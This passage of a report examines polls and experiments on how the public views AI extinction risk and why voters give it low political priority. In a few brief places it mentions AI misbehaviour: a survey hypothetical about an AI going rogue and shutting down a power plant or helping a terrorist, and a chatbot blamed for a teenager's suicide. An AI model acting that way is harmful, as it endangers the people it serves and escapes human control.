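Chinese respondents leaned toward safety, but a lean at least that large in either direction would turn up about 7% of the time if they had no preference. With more than 2,000 people making nine choices each, a preference as strong as Britain's should have been easy to detect. Lundgren and Tallberg's claim that the preference for safety holds across countries is therefore too strong for China.

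Yet agreement that AI requires regulation was strongest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States. Both results can be right if many Chinese people see regulation as a way to steer the industry's growth as well as restrain it. Some may also have hesitated to criticize a technology their government promotes.

The experiment provides little evidence about how people view catastrophic risk. A proposal to protect "people's safety against AI harms" could appeal to someone worried about biased policing as much as to someone worried about extinction. People who saw AI as a greater risk to society did prefer safety more strongly, but the survey question about risk didn't specify what kind. Respondents also had to choose between two sets of AI rules, so their choices don't show whether they would put AI ahead of prices or health care.

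### Translation, panels and the habit of agreeing

Small differences between countries can easily come from the survey itself. Lau and Nugroho warn in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that a question about AI can be clear in one country and confusing in another, because awareness and use of AI vary so much. Gallup is now asking about AI in more than 140 countries, which should eventually allow a better comparison.

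Translation is another problem, because even the professional translations of Lundgren and Tallberg's English questionnaire could shift a word's meaning. The usual Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, so some Chinese respondents may have been thinking of national security. But the German word *Sicherheit* has the same two meanings, and Germans showed one of the strongest preferences for safety, so translation alone probably doesn't explain the Chinese result.

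Online panels are a bigger worry in poorer countries, where they miss people without regular internet access. Lundgren and Tallberg set quotas for age, gender and education, but an Indian villager who is offline may still differ from an online respondent of the same age, gender and education. When Ipsos moved its Indian sample entirely online in April 2026, it stopped comparing the results with earlier ones.

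Acquiescence is also more common in some countries than in others. If 10% of people in one country and 30% in another agree with every statement, and everyone else splits evenly, a poll will show a 10-point gap even though considered opinion is the same in both. The same habit may affect comparisons between age groups. In its 32-country AI Monitor, Ipsos (2026) found that people under 35 were the most likely to be nervous about AI (52%) and the most likely to be excited about it (56%). Many people sincerely feel both, but a habit of agreeing would produce the same result.

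Lundgren and Tallberg's forced-choice questions avoid this problem, so they are more reliable for comparing countries than the agreement scores that rank China near the top in support for AI regulation.

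## Do warnings about extinction change what people believe or what they do?

Warnings about extinction raise people's estimates of the danger, though usually only a little. Nobody appears to have published a result on whether the warnings lead people to sign a petition, give money or write to Congress. The nearest evidence is a British study of other causes, in which giving people more facts changed their opinions but did not make them more likely to act.

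The belief explanation predicts that a convincing warning will change both people's beliefs and their readiness to act, while the priority explanation predicts that it may change only their beliefs. An experiment could test these predictions, but the warning would have to raise people's estimates of the risk substantially. Someone whose estimate goes from 10% to 11% has hardly any new reason to act under either explanation, so a lack of action wouldn't show which one is right.

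### Five headlines about the end of humanity

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI threatening humanity. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

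People who read headlines about existential threats rated AI as more capable of causing them, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. An increase of that size would result if about a quarter of readers raised their rating by one point and the rest didn't change theirs. On a ten-point scale in June, the rise was 0.31, about half as large relative to the length of the scale. That rise was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses. They had registered 69, enough for three or four to look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

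The capability question is also an imprecise measure of belief. It asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, and a respondent may think AI is capable of causing something that will never happen. To address this, Hoes and Gilardi added separate questions about likelihood and impact, but the clear effects they report are for capability.

The experiments mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The experiments give that worry little support. In May, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of significance after correction. In the larger June experiment, readers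 rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. In February, the extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harms.

So reading about extinction doesn't seem to make individuals worry less about other problems. Governments and funders have fixed budgets, though, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open whether talk of extinction diverts their money, expertise and attention.

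Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought existential catastrophes were much less likely than immediate harms, which fits the belief explanation. But they rated the impact of the two about equally. Human extinction would be worse than biased software or job losses, so either the top of the scale was too low to show the difference or people weren't picturing extinction when they answered.

In their experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether people would support a petition for responsible AI development and whether they would sign one. These results are the most needed for testing the two explanations, but Hoes and Gilardi don't report either in their article.

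### One argument, or an hour of them

AI Impacts tested arguments instead of headlines in an informal 2024 poll. In the main round, about 500 Americans estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one argument, and then estimated it again. Across the poll, the estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%, not far from the 26% and 15% that Rethink Priorities had found for extinction alone. After reading, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. On average, estimates rose by about 1.3 percentage points. The gap between the shares who raised and lowered their estimates would be at least this wide by chance about 6% of the time, so even this small effect is uncertain.

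The effect was also fragile. In an earlier round, AI Impacts had listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimate while 7 raised it. The argument from expert opinion, which campaigners often use, did worst. Its example of what experts believe was a 5% chance of extinction, which could reasonably lead anyone who had started at 20% to lower their estimate.

AI Impacts also included a dummy argument, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants found it more compelling than most of the real arguments, but it was among the worst at raising their estimates. Asking people which message they find compelling therefore may not show which one changes their minds.

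Asking people whether a warning changed their minds may also be unreliable. In a pilot study by Wilson, an advocate for AI safety, 52% said that a three-minute article on superintelligence had made them moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks. That is more than twice the share of AI Impacts' respondents who raised their estimates. The article may have been more persuasive, but people who have just read a warning can also guess which answer its author wants.

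The largest measured change comes from a much longer warning. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers the Harvard book talk of March 2026, where the audience heard a 13-minute case for extinction risk, a 35-minute moderated conversation that included counterarguments, and questions from the floor. Among the 89 people who answered surveys before and after the talk, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. They were estimating the risk if AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded, which probably raised both estimates.

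The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of the next, and a few people changing their answers was enough to raise it by 20 points. Most of the audience (61%) didn't change their answer.

An audience that starts at 50% obviously can't show what the public thinks. It can show how people who were willing to spend an evening on the subject responded to the arguments, because the study compares each person with themselves. Those who knew least moved most:

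| Had heard or read about the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

All four groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't just catching up. Most Americans are also new to these arguments, but an hour of them may not move the country by 12 points, because these 15 newcomers had chosen to attend and people who would never go may be harder to persuade. The study also had no control group, and attendees may have given the answers they knew the speaker wanted. The speaker, Nate Soares, co-wrote both the book and the study.

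Nearly all participants already agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority, though the share who *strongly* agreed rose from 73% to 85%. Nobody measured whether people did anything about the risk afterwards. The surveys came straight after the warning, so all these changes might fade. In Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, an older experiment with essays about AI risk, about two-thirds of the effect remained a month later, but the participants were readers of a blog that often discussed the subject.

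### The break-in that most people hadn't heard about

The messenger and the example may matter more than the length of the warning. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to record their reactions as they listened to a script about AI. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the July script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

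For its August focus groups, Engagious replaced the three executives in its script with an account of the break-in at Hugging Face. It reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says participants no longer dismissed future dangers as implausible fearmongering. Focus groups are small, and the August script differed in other ways, such as admitting that the danger sounds like science fiction, but the result fits AI Impacts' finding that appeals to expert opinion do badly.

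Most participants had not heard of the break-in before their session, and many were horrified. So another possible reason conservatives were no more worried about AI ending humanity in September 2026 than in 2023 is that many of them did not know about the break-in.

Engagious also found that participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, mandatory reports of worrying incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies. If that holds for the wider public, campaigners don't need to frighten people about extinction to win approval for such rules, but people who approve of the rules may not care enough to demand them.

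### What "most likely to take action" measured

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Their stated aim was to learn what would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In each of 15 questions, people saw four of the messages and picked the most and the least compelling. The messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last.

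Nobody in the study signed anything or contacted anyone. The method, called maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages they might otherwise all rate highly, but its scores show only how the messages compare with one another. The ranking could look the same whether the jobs messages would get 2% of people to write to Congress and the extinction messages 1%, the figures were 60% and 30%, or no message would get anyone to write.

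The paper's summary also overstates the result by calling existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". In the detailed results, it was worst or second-worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. People responded more to messages about weapons of mass destruction, which they had already heard of, than to messages about human extinction. The weapons messages did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Such weapons could also cause a catastrophe, so the test doesn't show that people dismiss catastrophic risk in general.

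The Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, are behind the paper. They want the public to demand regulation that reduces catastrophic risk, so they had no reason to hope that extinction messages would fail. But they had reasons to expect it, such as research suggesting that people avoid reminders of death, though they admit that nobody has tested whether this applies to warnings about AI. They also chose the messages. With only three per theme, one clumsy sentence can lower the average considerably, as a line about an AI therapist did for mental health. The low rank of existential risk is probably real, since it also does poorly in other surveys. Their advocacy is more apparent in the campaign strategy they base on that ranking, which needs evidence about action that the test didn't collect.

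Their own focus groups give a reason to doubt the winning theme. People cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A March 2024 experiment, described in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, also gives reason for doubt. The political scientists Menon and Zhang told some people that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, and others that it would arrive in 2030 or 2060. People who read the nearest date were not significantly more alarmed than those who read a later one. This is also weak evidence against the idea that people neglect AI's dangers because they seem far off, although participants may not have believed the date they read.

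### What makes people sign

The best evidence on action comes from Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, an AI model spent about seven minutes trying to persuade each participant to sign a real petition, while a control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic such as recycling. To sign, participants had to enter a name and email address on a petition page. None of the ten petitions was about AI extinction, but one called for action to stop the risk of nuclear war, which, like AI extinction, people fear but seldom name as a national problem.

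The conversations increased the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in September 2025 and 19.7 points in March 2026. In the 2025 experiment, participants could also donate some of their participation bonus, and the conversations increased the average donation by 8 pence.

Some models were instructed to argue from facts and evidence. In the 2025 experiment, this raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other approaches, but it didn't increase signing any more than they did (12 points, compared with 13). In 2026 the factual approach was the least effective of eight at getting signatures, adding 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and letting the model combine every technique added 23.7.

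Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how far an approach changed opinions and how far it changed behavior, but they had too few comparisons to rule out a moderate one. One experiment compared 15 combinations of model and approach, and the other compared eight approaches. Even with 15, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. A more informative finding is that the conversations changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, and behavior mainly among people who did.

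If AI is similar, this is good evidence for the priority explanation. A majority of Americans agreed with the CAIS statement in 2023, so many people should already be sympathetic enough to act if asked well, without first becoming more afraid. The same result would also complicate any future test, because a warning could produce signatures without changing what anyone believes about the risk. But a signature takes a minute and these participants were paid to sit through the conversation, neither of which is true of voting against a congressman over AI safety.

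Experiments about AI have started to measure behavior, but these experiments don't cover extinction. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) recorded signatures on Change.org petitions in a study about AI's effect on the economy, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy.

### Would rules about jobs and children reduce the risk of extinction?

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigners should lead with everyday harms and rely on the "policy demand" that results. A teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, for example, might push legislators to require safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators can then use these measures against larger dangers. They compare this to environmentalism, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually merged into one political cause.

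There is decent evidence that everyday harms attract more attention than extinction does. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed low even after the CAIS statement. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025 with news of a 16-year-old's death, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), by the Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research, ranks AI only 29th of 39 issues but finds that it gained more importance over the past year than any other. In the firm's tests of more than a thousand political videos, populist messages about AI and jobs increased support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did.

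*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, calls this work "optimizing disinformation" because one of the videos says AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. The criticism is fair, and if a message works because it exaggerates, campaigners learn little from it about how an honest one would do. But other research also finds that addressing everyday harms appeals to voters. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans and randomly varied a hypothetical candidate's party and position on AI. Both Trump and Harris voters said they would be more likely to support a candidate who wanted AI companies to be liable for harms to children. Toscano and Stone warn against taking such statements about votes too literally, and they didn't test a candidate who wanted to prevent a catastrophe.

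The objection to this strategy is that people who demand protection from one harm will get protection only from that harm. The Blue Rose video promises a guaranteed job, health care and housing, all paid for by corporations and billionaires. A voter persuaded by it would have no reason to ask for tests of whether a model can escape human control. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, told Transformer, in *A secret AI framework won't work*, that voters' main worry about AI is their own and their children's economic future, and the plan he was announcing aimed to keep Americans in work. The ballot measures of November 2026 are the clearest case so far. A town that bans large data centers protects its land and water, but the developer can still train the same model in another state.

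Trippenbach and colleagues concede much of this, writing that such campaigns could stall at "shallow interventions" like age limits on chatbots and that the spillover they hope for is not guaranteed. Nobody has yet documented a law that began as a response to an everyday harm and came to constrain the most dangerous models.

People who favor direct warnings about extinction can point to signs that the public will listen. According to *New Video*, a post by makers of documentaries about AI risk, one of their films passed 10 million views. On a fundraising page, the campaign group AIGSI × AISGF says about 5% of people who see its long Reddit ads click on them, at least eight times the usual rate. But views and clicks show curiosity at best, and nobody knows how many of the film's viewers went on to take any action.

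The choice between talking about everyday harms and talking about catastrophe may be less stark than the argument suggests. Engagious recommends starting with jobs, children and privacy, then moving on to Hugging Face, and only then raising catastrophe and the rules that might prevent it. Toscano and Stone's survey suggests that voters would accept one law for both kinds of harm. About 70% wanted major penalties for a company whose AI talked a depressed teenager into suicide, and almost exactly as many wanted them if an AI gave instructions to a terrorist or went rogue and shut down a power plant. But the details of such a law would matter a great deal. Fines after the fact might make companies more careful with teenagers, but they could not be imposed after extinction. Only rules that apply before a model is released, or before it is trained, could help with that.

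## Why might people who fear a catastrophe give it low political priority?

A quarter of American voters think AI is likely to cause human extinction but don't rank AI among their top two issues. Of six plausible explanations, the best supported are that voters don't see either party as better on AI and that more immediate events take up their attention. The danger seeming far off explains less than one might expect.

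### Climate change has the same gap

Climate change is the most useful comparison because researchers have tracked opinion about it since the 1980s. In a 2021 Gallup survey of 121 countries, 67% of people called it a threat to people in their own country. Yet only about 3% named climate change or the environment in Gallup's 107-country survey of national problems. In its October 2026 American poll, 1% did, the same share that named technology.

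Climate scientists largely agree that climate change is dangerous, and rising temperatures are easy to measure. Experts disagree about the danger of an AI catastrophe, which is also harder to measure, but their disagreement can't be the only reason AI ranks low as a political priority.

Hard times make people less concerned about the climate. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, cite research on the 2008 recession, when some people went from worrying about climate change to doubting that it was real or severe. This makes it harder to separate belief from priority, because people with more urgent problems may start to doubt the danger.

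Reminders of other crises can also reduce support for action. In an experiment described by Błaszczyk and Dyczek in *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (2025), Europeans supported climate policies less when the message mentioned Covid-19 or Russian military aggression than when it was only about climate.

Things that raise concern are harder to find. People who live through floods or heatwaves tend to take climate change more seriously, but Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) in which the effect on beliefs was small. News may have even less effect. Evensen and colleagues asked Britons whether they had heard about six subjects, including youth climate strikes, Australian wildfires and melting glaciers. Having heard of them was not clearly linked to any change in how serious people thought climate change was, though the pandemic may have hidden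 an effect.

Most of this research measures concern rather than political priority. Yeager and colleagues produced the largest rise in priority described so far by asking about the world's future instead of the country today.

### Is the danger too far away?

People may see no need to act now on a danger they expect to be decades away. Americans seem to think the most powerful AI is a long way off. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, most respondents thought companies would eventually build superhuman AI, but much later than AI that matches human experts.

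But distance in time can't explain the priorities of the 9% of Americans who told Rethink Priorities in April 2023 that extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years. According to The Argument's figures, only about 2% of voters both think extinction likely and put AI among their top two issues. If 9% of voters still think it could well happen within a decade, at least three-quarters of them must rank other issues higher. This estimate is rough because the surveys are three years apart and use different wording, but it suggests that many people would give AI low priority even if they thought the danger was close. Consistent with this, a nearer date for job-threatening AI did not significantly increase alarm in Menon and Zhang's experiment.

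A danger can also feel remote, however soon people expect it, because nothing in their lives has changed yet. Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing The Argument's poll, said that AI's dangers stay theoretical for voters who don't see its effects in their own lives. For most industries, voters in that poll opposed a ban on automation. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, already the most exposed to AI. Jain compared this to the overturning of *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court ruling that had protected abortion rights. Polls had shown that overturning it would be unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans once it happened.

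A pollster could test the simple version of this explanation by asking the same people when they expect a catastrophe and how they rank AI as an issue. The published results of the polls described here don't include that comparison.

### A government and two parties that few people trust with AI

Voters have little reason to demand action from a government they expect to fail. When CBS News (2026) asked American adults in May 2026 whether US government policy would make sure that AI is used appropriately, 47% said it probably would not, 20% said it certainly would not, and only 6% said it certainly would. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, a share that had changed little since 2023.

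These questions cover all of AI policy, so some respondents were probably thinking of deepfakes or jobs. In CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), respondents who doubted this were especially likely to expect AI to eliminate jobs.

Some people think nobody can stop AI. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 67% expected superhuman AI to be developed, while 23% thought the government or technical obstacles would prevent it. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver quoted earlier, said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." People don't seem to be leaving the problem to the industry either, since 74% told the Quinnipiac University Poll in September that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

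But distrust doesn't seem to stop people from wanting the government to act. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 83% of those who expected AI's impact to be very negative said the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive impact. In the CBS poll, 80% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans doubted that government policy would ensure AI is used appropriately. Democrats are also more likely than Republicans to want stricter rules.

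Much of this distrust may be aimed at whoever is in power. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. A Democrat who distrusts the Trump administration on AI has a reason to vote on the issue if she thinks her own party would do better.

Many voters don't think either party would handle AI better than the other. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democratic Party more on AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party more, and 39% trusted neither, according to Labow. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that most of the rest trusted both equally, and that only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better equipped to handle AI. Although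 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, few of them thought Democrats would do better.

In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in February and March, 20% preferred Republicans on AI and 19% preferred Democrats, while 33% thought neither party was good on it and 24% saw little difference (The Washington Times, 2026). In total, 57% had no preference, similar to the roughly 56% in AP-NORC's poll.

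Far more voters picked a side in a September New York Times/Siena poll, in which 42% trusted Republicans more on AI and 40% trusted Democrats more (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). The question probably pushed people to choose, but the parties were nearly tied on AI, while Democrats led on every other issue in the poll.

The parties' positions give voters little basis for choosing between them on AI. Rothschild describes Trump as pushing AI forward at full speed, other Republicans as taking more nuanced views, and Democrats as calling the issue urgent without agreeing on what to do. Even a voter who cares most about AI can't use that concern to choose between two candidates who seem equally bad on it.

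This is a good explanation of why fear of catastrophe rarely decides votes, but it can't fully explain Gallup's 1%. Gallup doesn't ask which party would solve the problem, so people can name a problem they think neither party will solve. A clearer choice between the parties on AI also may not raise its priority much. American voters have long had that choice on climate change, yet it scores no higher than technology in Gallup's poll.

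Voters may be starting to get a choice between the parties on AI. By September, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to tell YouGov that the risks of AI were very serious, with independents in between. If the parties take opposite sides, worried voters will have someone to vote for, but many Republicans may stop worrying, because people often adopt their party's view of a danger, as they have with climate change.

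### Attention runs out before worry does

The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis is that people have a limited capacity for worry, so greater worry about one threat leaves less for others. If that is right, a voter who becomes anxious about a war should become less anxious about AI. A related hypothesis is that people's *attention* is limited. In that case, the same voter would stop thinking or talking about AI, but would say they were just as worried about it if asked.

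The Covid-19 pandemic gave researchers an unusually good chance to compare worry with attention, because a huge new worry arrived almost everywhere at once. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool*, tracked both in the United States, Italy and China, along with news and Twitter coverage of various threats. As attention to Covid-19 and worry about it rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not.

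Evensen and colleagues found the same thing in Britain. They surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Their views of how serious climate change was did not change significantly on three of four measures. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by only 0.1 points on a five-point scale. Meanwhile, the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" dropped from 0.145% to 0.064%. New tweets about the pandemic would shrink every other topic's share, but they would have had to more than double the total number of tweets to cause this drop by themselves.

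In the June 2020 survey, 43% of respondents called Covid-19 the bigger threat to Britain's future and 42% chose climate change. For the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose Covid-19. Even during a lockdown, many people remembered the slower threat of climate change when asked about it.

Research on war is harder to interpret. Błaszczyk and Dyczek analyzed a 2023 phone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians and found that those hit hardest by the war were *more* worried about climate change. Of the people who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56% were highly worried, compared with 44% of those least affected. Błaszczyk and Dyczek say the first group was 2.35 times more likely to be highly worried, but that figure is an adjusted odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when read as a ratio of probabilities. The question was also about bad weather in the next three years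 rather than a distant threat, and someone whose home had lost power in an attack might reasonably fear a storm more. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed and cites other work in which climate concern fell during armed conflicts.

Overall, the evidence for limited attention is better than the evidence for limited worry. Limited attention fits what happened with AI in 2026, when Americans had a war with Iran and rising fuel prices to think about. They could be as worried as ever about human survival when Quinnipiac asked, yet not think of AI when Gallup asked for the country's most important problem. But limited attention can't explain why AI so consistently ranks below other issues. That must have some other cause, such as the lack of visible harm.

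### 2,000 birds or 200,000

People's reactions often don't grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake, a tendency called scope neglect. This might explain why people give a small chance of extinction low priority, even though extinction would be vastly worse than a recession.

The best-known demonstration is an experiment that the economist William Desvousges and colleagues published in 1993. They asked people how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000, so people offered only 10% more to save a hundred times as many birds.

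This result warrants caution. Exxon, which was facing damage claims over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, funded the work and stood to gain if such answers looked unreliable. The questionnaire also described even the largest number as about 2% of the bird population, so people may have reasonably thought of all three as small losses. Still, probably few people value human lives in strict proportion to their number, since someone horrified by the death of a million people can't feel 8,000 times as horrified by the death of 8 billion.

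Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated the impact of existential threats about the same as that of AI's immediate harms, so they may have treated extinction as just another very bad outcome. People who see extinction this way can give it low priority because they consider it unlikely, without giving extra weight to how much worse it would be.

Scope neglect alone can't explain why AI ranks below other issues, because it would only lead people to give extinction the same priority as smaller disasters. Its effect on how people rank AI is also untested. A researcher could test it by randomly assigning people to read that an AI catastrophe would kill a million people, a billion or everyone, then checking whether those given higher death tolls rank AI higher.

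### Worry that appears when a pollster asks

Many people who say they fear an AI catastrophe may rarely think about it. Rethink Priorities found in 2023 that fewer than one in ten Americans worried "a lot" or more in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. Worry was also more closely related to expecting net harm from AI than to expecting extinction. Rethink Priorities suggests that harms such as job losses may be easier to imagine than extinction, even for people who really believe AI could cause it.

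People also tend to raise subjects other than catastrophe when they can talk freely. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026), 1,087 adults recorded spoken answers to open questions about AI in March and April. The most common worries were lack of regulation, job loss, and misinformation and deepfakes. A few people said, unprompted, that even AI's builders don't seem to control it, but the firm doesn't list extinction among the common worries. The interviews took place before the break-in at Hugging Face, so the answers might be different now.

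Some of the polls' apparent concern must come from people who tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, or who answer without having a real opinion. But people can have an opinion about a danger they rarely think about, and the Annenberg surveys found that general views of AI's effects were fairly stable. A pollster would have to ask the same people about extinction twice to find out whether their views on it are stable too.

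### Belief, priority or neither?

| Explanation | What it supports | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The danger seems distant | Belief explanation | People who expect a catastrophe within 10 years rank AI no higher than those who expect one in 100 |
| Government won't help | Priority explanation | Equally worried people rank AI the same whether or not they trust the government |
| The parties offer no clear choice | Priority explanation | The parties take opposite sides and worried voters still ignore AI |
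| Attention is limited | Priority explanation | AI stays near the bottom even when no war or price rise dominates the news |
| The number of lives has little effect | Priority explanation | People rank AI higher when they read that more people would die |
| The worry is shallow | Neither | People mention extinction unprompted and give the same answers months later |

The classification of distance is the least certain. Distance supports the belief explanation if people expect a catastrophe only in the far future, but the priority explanation if they expect one soon and it doesn't feel real. Shallow worry fits neither explanation, because both apply only to people with a settled view of the danger, whether they consider it remote or serious.

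The explanations can also reinforce one another. A voter who sees no difference between the parties has less reason to follow news about AI, and if she doesn't follow it, she is unlikely to notice when a difference appears.

### Why a sensible voter might put prices first

Giving AI low priority can be rational, even for someone who takes the danger seriously. Suppose one candidate would save every citizen $500 by lowering prices, and the other would reduce a 1% risk of extinction to 0.99%. If we value a life at $10 million, that reduction is worth $1,000 to each person, so a voter should choose the second candidate. But if the second candidate would only reduce the risk to 0.999%, the benefit is worth $100, and she should choose the first.

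A voter's choice depends on how much a candidate would change the risk, as well as on how large the risk is. If voters think neither party would reduce the risk, it makes sense for them to vote entirely on other issues.

A single vote has almost no chance of deciding an election, which explains why she might never look into AI policy. That would take hours of reading, while she learns about prices every time she goes shopping. But the small chance doesn't explain why prices rank above AI, because it reduces the expected benefit of both policies by the same proportion. If her chance of deciding the election is 1 in 10 million, her expected personal benefit is a hundredth of a cent from the $1,000 policy and half that from the $500 one.

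Voters can also hold politicians to account more easily for prices than for extinction risk. By the next election, a voter will know whether her groceries cost less, but she won't be able to tell whether the risk of extinction fell from 1% to 0.99%, so a politician who achieved that reduction could expect little reward.

Each voter may reasonably wait for a party to offer a convincing plan. But if the parties are waiting for voters to demand one, neither side has much reason to move first, and everyone can end up worse off. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah teacher, told Ortutay and Sanders that she was frustrated by Trump's opposition to AI regulation but did not think Democrats would necessarily do better. She planned to stay skeptical "until I see anything coming from anyone".
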